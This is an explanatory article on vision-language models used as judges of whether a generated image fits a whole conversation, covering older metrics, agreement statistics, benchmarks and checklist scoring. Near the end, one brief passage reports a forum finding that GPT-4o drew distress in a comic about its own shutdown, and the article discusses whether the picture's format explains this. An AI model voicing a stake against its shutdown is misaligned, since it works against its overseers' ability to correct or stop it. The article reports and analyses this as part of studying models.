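# Vision-language models as judges of whether a generated image fits a conversation

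## What a model judge is and why image generation came to need one

AI assistants can now generate images in the middle of a conversation. To assess whether an image fits the conversation so far, researchers often give both to a second AI model, called a judge, which returns a score. This practice grew out of automatic measures of image quality and the use of language models to grade text.

A generated picture's *fit* is how well it suits the whole conversation before it, not only the last request. Suppose a woman spends six turns planning her father's seventieth birthday party with an assistant. She mentions early on that he keeps bees, and in the fourth turn she moves the party from the garden to the village hall because of the forecast. Then she asks for a picture for the invitation, and the assistant produces an old man beside a beehive on a sunny lawn. The picture is decent and answers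 the last request, but it puts the party in the wrong place. A person who reads all six turns will notice this within a minute or so. But a developer comparing two versions of the assistant may have ten thousand such conversations, and at a minute each, one rater would need about 167 hours to go through them once. Developers turn to model judges largely because human ratings of fit take so long.

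### What a judge takes in and gives back

A vision-language model (VLM), which many papers call a "multimodal large language model", takes images and text as input and answers in text. A judge is a model prompted or trained to rate or compare the outputs of other models. Prompting requires only written instructions to a general-purpose model, while training adjusts a model for judging. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several trained text judges, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus.

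A judge prompt contains the criteria, the material the output should suit, the output itself and a format for the reply. OpenAI's developer guide *Image Evals for Image Generation and Editing Use Cases* (2026) has a typical layout. A system prompt sets the task, a block of text gives the original request and the criteria, the image follows, and the judge must return pass or fail with a reason. The guide's test cases have a field for a single prompt but not for a conversation, so to judge the birthday picture, a developer would have to put all six turns where the guide puts the request.

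The reply can take several forms. A *pointwise score* rates a single output, such as 4 out of 5. A *pairwise comparison* picks the better of two outputs, such as the garden picture and another set in a hall. *Checklist scoring* splits the question into specific requirements and combines the answers. Here, the requirements are that the picture shows an older man, includes a hive, is set indoors, and leaves room for the invitation text. If the garden picture fails only the indoor requirement, it scores 0.75 when the developer averages the answers and 0 when the developer requires all four to be met.

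The number of pairwise comparisons grows faster than the number of assistants. Ten assistants make 45 pairs, so ten thousand conversations require 450,000 comparisons but only 100,000 pointwise scores. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note this growth in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, but add that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to fluctuate more when a developer changes the judge model.

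### Measures that came before judges

*Multimodal Dialogue Response Generation* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task of replying to a conversation with text or a newly generated picture. Its system, Divter, writes a description of a suitable picture from the dialogue and passes it to an image generator. The paper evaluated the pictures with Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), two standard measures of image quality. Inception Score is higher when an image classifier assigns each generated picture to one class with high probability and the set covers many classes. FID compares the statistics of visual features in a set of generated pictures with those in a set of real ones, and a lower score is better.

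Neither calculation uses the conversation, so both numbers would stay the same if someone shuffled the ten thousand pictures at random among the ten thousand conversations.

In Sun and colleagues' own results, FID and Inception Score barely changed when Divter's picture descriptions got much worse. Leaving out Divter's pre-training on text dialogues cut the descriptions' BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference description, from 15.08 to 1.99. FID went only from 29.16 to 29.78, and Inception Score from 15.8 to 15.5. Human raters, however, distinguished image quality from fit. Pictures from SCAN, a system that retrieves existing photographs, averaged 1.95 for image quality but only 0.96 for consistency with the background of the dialogue. Divter's generated pictures averaged 1.83 and 1.61.

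CLIPScore at least brings in some text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built it on CLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image into one vector *v* and a caption into one vector *c*, each a list of 512 numbers in the version they used, and matching pairs end up pointing in similar directions. The score is

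CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0).

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors align. In practice it ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.75. Hessel and colleagues designed the score to rate captions and found it relatively weak on news captions, which depend on knowledge from outside the picture. Researchers in image generation used it instead to rate pictures against prompts.

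This design works poorly for long conversations. One vector has to represent all six turns of the birthday conversation, which include both "garden" and "hall", and nothing in the formula indicates that the later word cancels the earlier one. A developer could summarise the conversation first, but the score would then measure how well the image fits the summary, and anything the summary left out would not count.

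Another approach compares the generated picture with a real one. Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov (2023), in *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models*, took dialogues in which two people discuss a photograph, generated a picture from each dialogue, and measured its CLIP similarity to the photograph. This measure does respond to context. As the input grew from one round of dialogue to ten, similarity rose from 0.528 to 0.645 for their model and from 0.552 to 0.622 for Stable Diffusion, a standard image generator. The comparison works because each conversation describes one existing image. The birthday invitation has no single right picture, and an excellent one could look nothing like the reference a researcher chose.

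Nikzad Khasmakhi, Asgari-Chenaghlu and colleagues (2023), in *ConvGenVisMo*, wrote that nobody had yet proposed clear metrics for conversational image generation. Their own benchmark of 180 conversations also relied mainly on comparing images with a reference. Older scores remained in use the next year. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *BI-MDRG*, reported Inception Score for image quality, though they added a separate measure of whether an object, such as the user's dog, stayed the same from one picture to the next. *An End-to-End Model for Photo-Sharing Multi-modal Dialogue Generation* (2024) used Inception Score and FID.

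### Measuring agreement with people

Any replacement for these measures has to match human ratings, and studies measure the match with a few statistics. For example, people might rate four pictures 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10.

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A judge that gives the four pictures 7, 8, 9 and 10 has a Pearson correlation of 1, because its scores rise by one point for every two-point rise in the human scores. *Spearman correlation* applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order counts. A judge that gives 1, 2, 3 and 10 has a Spearman correlation of 1 but a Pearson correlation of 0.89, because its last step is much larger than the others. Swapping its scores for the middle two pictures would lower the Spearman correlation to 0.8.

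*Mean absolute error* is the average gap between the judge's score and the human score, regardless of which is higher. For the judge that gave 7, 8, 9 and 10, the gaps are 5, 4, 3 and 2, which average 3.5 points. This judge has perfect *rank agreement*, meaning it puts the pictures in the same order as people do, but poor *scale agreement*, meaning it seldom gives a picture the same score as people do.

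For verdicts such as pass and fail, the usual statistic is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a person and a judge each pass 90 of 100 pictures and agree on 84. Two raters who each passed 90 percent at random would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. Sun and colleagues reported kappas between 0.63 and 0.68 in their human evaluations.

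In a pairwise comparison, a judge that picks at random between two pictures will agree with a person half the time. The *chance level* is therefore 50 percent, and 60 percent agreement is only a little better than chance. If "tie" is allowed as a third answer, a judge that picks at random among the three will agree only a third of the time. Agreement percentages from studies that allow ties therefore cannot be compared directly with those from studies that don't.

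### From text judges to judges of pictures

Zheng and colleagues did the most to establish the method, working with text. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six chat models, and asked both GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, to pick the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85 percent of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81 percent. The rate at which human raters agree with one another is the *human ceiling*, the benchmark for how often a judge agrees with them.

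Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which reduces the comparison between GPT-4 and people from 1,343 votes to 859. When the excluded votes are counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with humans on 66 percent of first-turn votes and humans agreed with one another on 63 percent, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. GPT-4 was about as good as another human rater, on a task where human raters often disagree.

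When the two turns of a conversation were in separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier answer that the follow-up question referred to. Showing it the complete conversation in a single prompt reduced the problem considerably.

Once VLMs such as GPT-4V could take in images, the same method became possible for pictures. Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, gave VLMs a generated image, the instruction behind it and written rules, and asked for scores from 0 to 10 with a short reason. They compared the results with existing human ratings of 29 image models across seven tasks. On pictures generated from a text prompt, the Spearman correlations with human ratings of how well the picture matched the prompt were:

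| Rater | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | −0.08 |
| LLaVA, an open VLM | 0.18 |
| GPT-4V | 0.49 |
| Other human raters | 0.50 |

This was strong evidence that a capable VLM could replace CLIPScore for single prompts, although the test covered only five image generators. It was weaker evidence that the scores were accurate, because a human ceiling of 0.50 means the raters differed a lot from one another. The choice of judge model also mattered a great deal, since BLIP-2, another open VLM, gave every image a zero.

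Results were worse for text-guided editing, where the judge sees an original picture and a changed version. GPT-4V reached 0.26, against 0.42 for human raters. GPT-4o, which Ku and colleagues added in a later revision, reached 0.41. Both models are old (OpenAI's guide of January 2026 uses GPT-5.2 as its default judge), so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current judges. Editing is the closest of the seven tasks to a conversation, in which users often ask for changes to an earlier picture, but every picture in the study was made from a single instruction with no conversation before it.

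The other early study, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested VLMs as judges of written replies rather than images. The researchers collected 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction, such as a chart with a question about it, and six VLMs wrote about 17,000 replies. VLMs then rated those replies in separate calls, and six of the researchers supplied the human judgements. GPT-4V, the best judge, agreed with the humans on which reply was better 77 percent of the time excluding ties and 64 percent including them. Its scores for individual replies had a Pearson correlation of 0.49 with the humans' scores, compared with 0.30 for Gemini's.

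Many studies of VLM judges likewise have them rate texts about images, not generated images. When the output is a text, the image is part of the question, and a judge can often catch a vague or self-contradictory reply from its wording alone. In the birthday example, the mistake is in the generated image, so the judge has to recognise a lawn and connect it with something the user wrote in the fourth turn. A VLM that is good at the first task could still be poor at the second. A figure such as Chen and colleagues' 77 percent is therefore indirect evidence of how well a VLM judges whether a generated image fits a conversation, and a reader has to check what the judge was rating before applying such a figure to generated images.

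## What it means for an image to fit a conversation

An image fits a conversation to the degree that it meets the requirements that apply when the assistant produces it. The user states some of these requirements, and a careful listener would infer others from what the user said. Later messages can add, change or cancel requirements, so anyone judging fit has to decide which ones still apply.

### An invented example

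In this invented conversation, a man asks an assistant for a birthday card for his sister and mentions that she is afraid of dogs. The assistant draws a garden with a cake on a tea table under an apple tree, in daylight and in flat, bold colours. He asks for a watercolour style, and the assistant repaints the same garden. He then asks for an evening scene with lanterns, and the assistant paints the garden at dusk with paper lanterns hanging from the tree. His fourth message is "go back to the first version but keep the lanterns".

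On the most natural reading, he wants the original garden, in daylight and flat colours, with the paper lanterns in the tree. Three candidate images fall short:

- The *puppy card* has the original garden and the lanterns, but also a puppy asleep under the table.
- The *dusk card* is the watercolour evening scene again, almost unchanged.
- The *new-garden card* has daylight, flat colours and lanterns, and is the best drawn of the three. But the apple tree has become a willow, and the table and cake are different.

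Anyone who knows what a birthday card is for can infer from what the man said about his sister that the card shouldn't include dogs, even though he never asked the assistant to leave them out.

### Four things that resemble fit

The puppy card fits the latest prompt well, since it restores the first version and keeps the lanterns. It fails only because the man said three messages earlier that the sister fears dogs. Some benchmarks deliberately measure only the fit to the latest prompt. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested image editors on sequences of up to eight instructions. For edits that build only on the previous picture, a judge scores instruction following from the picture before the edit, the picture after it and the current instruction. A judge with only those inputs can't detect a conflict with an earlier message, such as the one about the sister.

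Fit includes whether a picture belongs at a given point in the conversation, since sometimes the user hasn't asked for one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chat system whose model can add a picture without being asked. Its developers required annotators to agree on whether a picture was appropriate at that turn and whether the prompt sent to the image generator captured the full conversation.

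Visual quality is also separate from fit, as the new-garden card shows. One of the MTEdit tests used brief follow-up requests, such as for longer and longer flower stems. Between the first and fourth turns, the instruction-following score of Google's Nano Banana 2 fell from 9.68 to 6.38 out of 10, while its image-quality score barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.13 out of 5. The scoring rule accounts for part of the drop in instruction following, because a sequence that scores below 6 on instruction following or content consistency gets zero for both on every later turn.

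People may find it hard to separate an image's visual quality from its consistency with the text. *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), whose nine rating dimensions cover both single turns and whole conversations, found correlations of up to 0.81 between human ratings of the two. Perhaps good generators do well on both, or perhaps raters judge polished pictures to be more consistent with the text than they are.

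The dusk card fits poorly because it is too consistent with the image before it. Consistency contributes to fit only where the user wants things to stay the same. *IMUG-Bench* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by scoring the changes a request calls for separately from the features that should stay unchanged.

Helpfulness depends on facts outside the conversation, which a judge of fit doesn't have. Suppose the man plans to print the card in black and white but never mentions it. A card in pale colours could fit everything he said and still be useless to him. Asking him a question might have helped more than making another picture. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the assistant has to decide whether to ask one more question before it makes an image. A second model plays the user and answers from a hidden description of the picture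 the user wants. Comparing the final picture with that description would test whether the user got what they wanted, including details that never came up.

### One turn and the whole conversation

*Turn-level fit* is how well one image suits everything said and shown before it. *Conversation-level fit* is how well all the assistant's images together suit the whole conversation.

Judging turn-level fit already requires the conversation's history, though some earlier turns matter more than others. For every turn after the first, Meng and colleagues recorded which earlier turns it depends on. In the card conversation, the fourth turn depends on the first for the garden and the fear of dogs, and on the third for the lanterns. It doesn't depend on the second, because going back to the first version cancels the watercolour.

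People also draw on the whole conversation when they imagine a suitable picture. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Share Images, Too!*, asked annotators to read two-person chats, typically about 12 messages long, up to the point where someone shared a photo. The annotators described a fitting image and highlighted the words they had relied on. The sentence that prompted the photo usually came just before it, but the annotators also highlighted words from the beginning and middle of the chat.

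Scores for single turns don't combine in any obvious way into a score for the conversation. Suppose the four cards score 9, 5, 9 and 9 out of 10, because the second contained a dog. The average is 8. Under the MTEdit rule, the scores become 9, 5, 0 and 0, which average 3.5. That rule makes sense for a scripted series of edits, where each edit builds on a mistake that nobody corrects. In a real conversation, the man would complain about the dog and the assistant could remove it, but the repaired card would still score zero under the rule.

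Neither calculation catches gradual drift. If the assistant redraws the garden slightly differently each time, no single change may look serious, but the fourth garden could look little like the first.

### Requests that refer back

When each edit builds on the one before, an image generator can get by with the latest picture alone. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Markov Multi-Round Conversational Image Generation with History-Conditioned MLLMs*, call such conversations *Markov* and express the shortcut as

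p(next image | new instruction, whole history) ≈ p(next image | new instruction, latest image).

Given the latest image and the new instruction, the rest of the history makes almost no difference to what the next image should be. This stops being true when a user says "undo the last two changes". To train a model on such requests, Zhang and colleagues took sequences of five pictures and added final instructions that combined an undo with a new edit. If the user undoes two changes, the correct result applies the new edit to the third picture, not the fifth. In another set of conversations, the first picture shows two named people, the second request is for a portrait of one, and the third is for a portrait of the other, so the latest picture doesn't show the person in the third request.

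Zhang and colleagues judged their trained model mainly by looking at the images it generated. The evidence that the training worked is therefore fairly weak, but their account of the problem doesn't depend on that evidence.

The card conversation is harder than a simple undo because no earlier picture has everything the right card needs. The garden and style come from the first picture, the lanterns from the third, and the need to avoid dogs from the first message. A judge that saw only the last picture and the last message couldn't tell the new-garden card from the right one.

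The man never asked for an apple tree, either. A willow would have fit equally well in the first card, but once the assistant had drawn an apple tree, the tree became part of "the first version". Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing with people's ages. One of their prompts didn't give the age of a character called Lucas, so the first picture could show him as a child or a teenager. If it showed him as a teenager, the later pictures had to as well.

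An edited image may need to restore details that something covered earlier in the conversation. *Making Implicit Preservation Intent Explicit in Conversational Image Editing* (Han, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owl whose chest is hidden by flowers. When the user asks to remove the flowers, the original feather pattern should come back, although the request doesn't mention it and the latest picture doesn't show it. A new pattern, however convincing, would be wrong for the same reason as the willow.

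Han and colleagues built 4,400 such sequences and compared the uncovered region with the earlier picture, using pixel and feature similarity rather than a VLM judge. The editor Flux.2 scored 0.386 on regions that had been hidden and 0.525 on regions that should have stayed the same. In a subset of 200 sequences, rewriting the request to state what should return raised Gemini 2.5's score on hidden regions from 0.538 to 0.616, so part of the difficulty was that the editor had to infer the requirement.

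Han and colleagues count something as persistent if no instruction so far has changed it. This definition works for the owl but not for "go back". The third message changed the sky over the garden from day to dusk, so the daylight sky no longer counts as persistent, yet the fourth message brings it back. A judge of fit therefore has to track what the user has cancelled as well as what they have left alone.

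Unrelated messages can make this harder. *ChatUMM* (2026) describes training data with conversations in which "distractor" turns separate a request from the earlier turns that introduced its subjects.

### When many pictures would fit

After the man's first message, thousands of different cards would have fitted. This is normal, as *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) explains, because any description of reasonable length leaves out most of what a picture has to show, such as the light, the viewpoint and the style. Some of the missing details have a default. A monkey cutting a cake needs something to cut with, and people wear clothes unless the text suggests otherwise. Other details depend on where the user lives, such as what counts as breakfast. Many have no default, so any reasonable choice is fine.

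*The Image Reconstruction Game*, by Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026), by contrast, studies a task with a right answer. One model describes a target picture, over several turns, to a second model that tries to reproduce it. A judge can rate how close the result comes to the target, but even the best automated judge reached only slight to fair agreement with human preferences.

Most conversations fall between these cases, and the room for choice shrinks as they go on. By the fourth turn, the man's requests and the assistant's earlier drawings have fixed the tree, the table, the cake, the style and the lanterns, so it is reasonable to compare the new card with the first one.

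### When a picture expresses more than the text

An image has to show details that a sentence can leave open, and those details can carry meaning. For example, *EmoFeedback²* (2025) is a system for controlling the emotion in generated images. Given the neutral prompt "Person sitting on storefront ledge, looking up", it produced faces ranging from grave to laughing as the researchers changed the target emotion. All of the images match the prompt, but only some would suit a birthday card.

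Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, measured what image generators add when a prompt doesn't mention a person's race, gender or similar attributes. Of the four generators tested, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the prompt most often, in 99.6 percent of its pictures, and also had the highest average stereotype score, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers mainly kept prompts for which another generator, Qwen-Image, leaned towards a stereotype, so the score doesn't describe ordinary prompts. But the results show that a picture can match its prompt and still add something the user may not want.

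The additions can also seem to express the model's own attitude. In April 2025, Daniel Tan and a co-author who writes as eggsyntax reported on the forum LessWrong that GPT-4o was more opinionated and emotional in images than in text. The picture's format may explain part of such a difference. A comic usually needs a character with something at stake, so a model that draws one about its own shutdown may show distress only because comics are usually dramatic. Asking for the same comic as a written script would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of drawing.

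An example in *ValueGround* (2026) suggests that a model's answer can change between text and pictures even without the comic format. The model Gemma was asked whether a woman earning more than her husband is almost certain to cause problems. It chose "disagree" when the options were in words, but chose the picture of a tense, unhappy couple when the options were pictures. This is a single case, and Gemma was choosing between pictures, not generating them.

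An image's fit depends on whether what it adds conflicts with the conversation. If a user asks for a dramatic comic about a robot facing shutdown, a distressed robot fits well. If the assistant has just written that shutdown doesn't trouble it and the user asks for an illustration of that answer, a distressed robot contradicts the text. A judge that checks only for a robot and an off switch would pass the image in both cases.

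### Whether there is one right answer

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that an item can have several correct ratings because the item or the criteria are ambiguous, or because raters disagree on principle. Either reason could apply to the card conversation.

The fourth message is ambiguous. Lanterns do little in daylight, so the man might want the original drawing style but with the evening sky. One rater could give such a card 5 out of 5 and another 2, and neither would be wrong. The assistant could ask him what he meant, but a judge that scores the card afterwards can't.

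Raters who read a message the same way can still disagree about what makes an image fit it. One may think a small puppy spoils the card completely, while another may think it a less serious mistake than a different garden. In Dai and colleagues' study, twelve people rated how stereotypical each picture was, and their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.65. Carelessness may explain some of the disagreement, but people also differ about what counts as a stereotype.

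Other disagreements do have a right answer. A rater who gives the puppy card full marks because they missed the puppy is wrong, and so is a judge that does the same.

A judge can therefore find the right answer to some questions about fit, such as whether the picture contains a dog. Where a message is ambiguous, researchers would do better to record every defensible rating than to average them. If five people rate a card 5 and five rate it 1, the mean is 3, which nobody gave. Requiring annotators to agree, as CharacterFlywheel did, avoids such averages, but if contested cases are then dropped from the data, the judge isn't tested on them.

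The developer should decide how to weigh one failure against another and write that decision into the judge's instructions. If the instructions treat a dog as worse than a changed garden, a judge that prefers the new-garden card to the puppy card has applied them correctly. Another developer could reasonably rank the two failures the other way, and the same preference would then be wrong.

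## How a judge is asked to score an image against a conversation

A developer using a model to score fit must decide how much of the conversation the judge sees and what kind of answer it gives. The main procedures are an overall score, a relevance threshold for filtering data, a checklist of requirements, and the probability that the judge answers "yes" to a question about the image. These procedures can rank the birthday cards from the invented conversation quite differently. The scores below are also invented.

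### One overall score

*MINOS* (2025) has a typical prompt for rating a single generated image. The judge writes a short analysis and then a rating from 1 to 5. The order matters because a VLM writes one word at a time, so the analysis can affect the rating only if it comes first.

To score fit, the developer also gives the judge the conversation, including the earlier pictures. Chen and colleagues do this in MTEdit for edits that depend on the history. Their judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, receives every instruction and picture in the sequence and gives one score from 0 to 10 for following instructions and another for keeping the content consistent. In one set of tests, a constraint from an early instruction has to hold in all the later pictures, much as the sister's fear of dogs does in the card conversation.

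Even with the full history, a judge needs instructions on which earlier picture to compare the new one with. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026), the judge receives all the prompts and pictures but compares the last picture with the one immediately before it. If the user asked for a change and the picture is essentially the same, the score for following the prompt must be low. The dusk card would score low under this rule because it repeats the previous picture almost unchanged. *MT-EditFlow* (2026) instead checks consistency against the original picture, because the previous one may already have drifted from it.

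Neither comparison works for every request in the card conversation. When the man asks for an evening scene, the watercolour style should stay, so the judge has to compare the new card with the second one. A comparison with the first card would count the watercolour as a mistake, although he asked for it. When he asks to go back, the judge has to compare everything except the lanterns with the first card.

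Suppose a judge reads the whole conversation and gives the right card 5, the new-garden card 3, and the puppy and dusk cards 2 each. The assistant forgot an early remark when it made the puppy card and ignored the latest request when it made the dusk card, but the developer can't tell this from the scores. Separate scores help a little. *AnchorEdit* (2026) uses a VLM to rate each turn from 1 to 10 for visual consistency and again for following the instruction, which would distinguish the new-garden card from the dusk card. It is less clear which score the puppy should lower.

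### A threshold for filtering data

Researchers also use scores to decide which examples to keep in a dataset. Mishra, Budagam and colleagues (2026), in *Router-Suggest*, studied software that completes a user's half-typed chat message. They needed conversations in which a picture helps to predict what the user will type, so they took dialogues with pictures from two existing datasets and asked GPT-4V to rate each picture's relevance:

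| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The picture contradicts the dialogue or misleads the reader |
| 2 | The dialogue ignores the picture |
| 3 | The picture is loosely relevant, but the dialogue makes sense without it |
| 4 | The picture adds context and the dialogue refers to it |
| 5 | The dialogue wouldn't make sense without the picture |

They kept pictures rated 4 or 5, which removed over 66 percent of the samples.

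GPT-4V received only the part of the dialogue where someone shared the picture and up to three messages after it. Its rating therefore measured how much the later messages depended on the picture, not whether the picture suited the earlier ones. If the man responds to the puppy card with "No, she's terrified of dogs!", his message makes no sense without the picture, so the card could easily get a 5. If he responds to the right card with "Thanks. Any ideas for a present?", that card could get a 2. This is reasonable for Mishra and colleagues' purpose, but filtering a dataset this way doesn't select for images that fit the conversation.

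A developer could adapt the filter by showing the judge the messages before the picture. With the overall scores above and a threshold of 4, the filter would keep only the right card. It would discard both the new-garden card, which scored 3, and the puppy card, which scored 2. A small change in how the judge separates 3 from 4 could change the dataset a lot.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may favour dialogues in which the picture's role is obvious. A filter for fit could have a similar bias. If the judge often misses subtle remarks early in a conversation, it will misjudge the pictures that depend on them, which are the most useful ones for testing an assistant's memory.

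### A checklist for each image

IMUG-Bench, which Meng and colleagues released in June 2026, uses checklist scoring. It has 3,113 scripted conversations of two to six turns each, with 12,034 turns in total. It tests models that can answer questions about pictures and generate them, so some turns contain a multiple-choice question and others contain a request for an image. The researchers wrote templates for 97 kinds of task, such as rearranging furniture or showing the result of a chemical reaction. Language models filled in the details, and two people checked the results.

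Each image request comes with its own list of requirements, which cover both what should change and what should stay the same. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, gives the picture an integer from 0 to 5 on each requirement. A 5 means the picture meets it perfectly, a 3 means it broadly meets it but with noticeable inaccuracies, and a 0 means it has nothing in common with what the requirement describes. The score for the turn is

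S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / (5N),

where *N* is the number of requirements and *s*ᵢ is the score on requirement *i*. Dividing by 5*N* puts the result between 0 and 1.

For the fourth turn of the card conversation, the checklist and scores might look like this:

| Requirement | Right card | Puppy card | Dusk card | New-garden card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper lanterns hang in the tree | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
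| The scene is in daylight | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The colours are flat and bold | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The tree, table and cake match the first card | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| There are no dogs | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Turn score** | **1.00** | **0.80** | **0.60** | **0.84** |

Unlike an overall score, the checklist shows why each card lost points.

To check the judge, Meng and colleagues sampled one response per task from each of five models and compared the judge's scores with ratings by two people. They report an average Pearson correlation of 0.804, but this includes multiple-choice questions for which the judge had to work out the right answer from a generated picture. For image scores alone, the average correlations for the benchmark's three task classes were 0.771, 0.760 and 0.729. The lowest single correlation, 0.662, was for pictures by GPT-5 Image Mini, the highest-scoring model, on tasks about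 cause and effect.

These correlations are fairly high, but Meng and colleagues don't report how well the two people agreed with each other, so we can't compare the correlations with human agreement. They describe the human check as "manual re-scoring", and if the raters used the same lists of requirements as the judge, we can't tell from the correlations whether the lists left anything out.

Image scores fell at every turn for all eight models that Meng and colleagues tested, while scores on text questions showed no consistent trend. The image scores of three of the models, as percentages, were:

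| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 94.3 | 84.9 | 79.1 | 78.1 | 77.5 | 54.8 |
| Nano Banana | 92.9 | 82.3 | 74.7 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 58.7 |
| BAGEL | 68.5 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 43.2 | 42.7 | 24.7 |

Meng and colleagues attribute the decline to mistakes in early pictures that carry over into later ones. That probably explains part of the decline, but the turns also differ in difficulty. A first-turn picture has no earlier pictures to stay consistent with, so later pictures have more ways to lose points. The conversations also vary in length, and only six-turn tasks contribute to the last column. GPT-5 Image Mini's score fell by only 1.6 points between the third and fifth turns, less than one would expect if mistakes were steadily accumulating.

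### Who decides which history matters

The IMUG-Bench judge receives the current request, the requirements, the new picture, and the earlier pictures that the annotators linked to that turn, but not the whole conversation. In the card conversation, it would receive the first and third cards but not the message about the sister's fear of dogs. The puppy would therefore count against the card only if the requirements included "no dogs". Otherwise, the puppy card would score 1.00, the same as the correct card.

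Choosing the history in advance gives the judge less to read and the right pictures to compare for each turn, including when the user asks to go back. It also holds every assistant to the same list of requirements, which people can inspect and correct. A judge that reads the full conversation has to select the relevant messages itself, and may select different ones for two pictures from the same conversation.

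But a mistake in the list affects every assistant's score. If the person writing it leaves out the requirement about dogs, no assistant loses points for drawing one, however well the judge works. The list is also much easier to write for a scripted conversation than for a real one, where the user's next request depends on what the assistant has just drawn. A requirement such as "the tree matches the first card" works whatever tree the assistant drew, but nobody can prepare a requirement for a remark the user hasn't made yet.

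Some benchmarks also give the judge a reference, which is an example of a correct result. *WEAVE* (Chow, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes 100 tasks that often depend on earlier pictures, such as removing an object and later putting it back. Its judge, GPT-4.1, checks a list of key points using the reference picture, the original picture and the editing instruction. For the fourth turn of the card conversation, the reference could be the first card with lanterns added. A reference would be much less useful for the first turn because there is no single right card.

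Chow and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's scores with those of three human experts on 100 pictures from each of three image generators, and found Pearson correlations consistently above 0.8. They also found that Claude Opus 4.1 gave similar scores to GPT-4.1, and concluded that the choice of judge makes little difference. Two models are weak evidence for that conclusion, and both could make the same mistakes.

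### What an average hides

Suppose the checklist for the fourth card has only four requirements: daylight, flat colours, the same garden, and lanterns. One card scores 5, 5, 4 and 1, because the lanterns are just a faint smudge in the tree. Another scores 4, 4, 4 and 3, because everything is there but slightly off, and the lanterns are a noticeably different shape. Each card totals 15 out of 20, for a turn score of 0.75. But only the first card breaks an explicit request, because the man said to keep the lanterns.

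Reporting the lowest requirement score next to the average would distinguish the two cards, whose lowest scores are 1 and 3. The developer could also mark some requirements as essential and fail any picture that scores below 3 on one of them. This would make the result depend more on single scores, so one mistake by the judge, such as taking a cushion for a dog, could fail a good card.

The average also depends on how the developer divides up the requirements. In the five-item checklist above, the new-garden card scores 0.84 and the puppy card 0.80. Suppose the developer splits "the tree, table and cake match the first card" into three requirements, and the new-garden card scores 1 on each while the puppy card scores 5. The new-garden card then gets 23 out of 35, or 0.66, and the puppy card gets 30 out of 35, or 0.86. The puppy card now ranks first, although the pictures and the judge's opinion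 of them haven't changed.

### The probability of a "yes"

A VLM chooses each word by assigning a probability to every possible next word. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, used this to define VQAScore. They show a VLM the image, ask whether it shows a given text, and read off the probability of "Yes":

VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.")

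If the probability of "Yes" is 0.95 for one picture and 0.60 for another, the VLM would normally answer "Yes" for both, but VQAScore still ranks the first higher. The method needs a model that provides these probabilities. When a judge scores from 1 to 5, developers can similarly average the five scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the number the judge writes.

VQAScore did much better than CLIPScore on Winoground, a test in which two captions use the same words in a different order and the scorer has to match both with the right pictures. CLIPScore succeeded on 7.8 percent of examples, below the 16.7 percent expected by chance. VQAScore reached 46.0 percent with Lin and colleagues' own model, CLIP-FlanT5, compared with 85.5 percent for people. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, later reached 75.5 percent by running the same method with a newer VLM, Qwen3.5-27B.

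Ramos and colleagues also compared VQAScore with two checklist methods, DSG and Soft-TIFA, in which a model turns a caption into yes-or-no questions. All three used Qwen3.5-27B. On GenAI-Bench, a set of generated images with human ratings, VQAScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.698 with the ratings, compared with 0.549 for DSG and 0.546 for Soft-TIFA. On another set, TIFA160, Soft-TIFA did slightly better than VQAScore (0.762 against 0.737).

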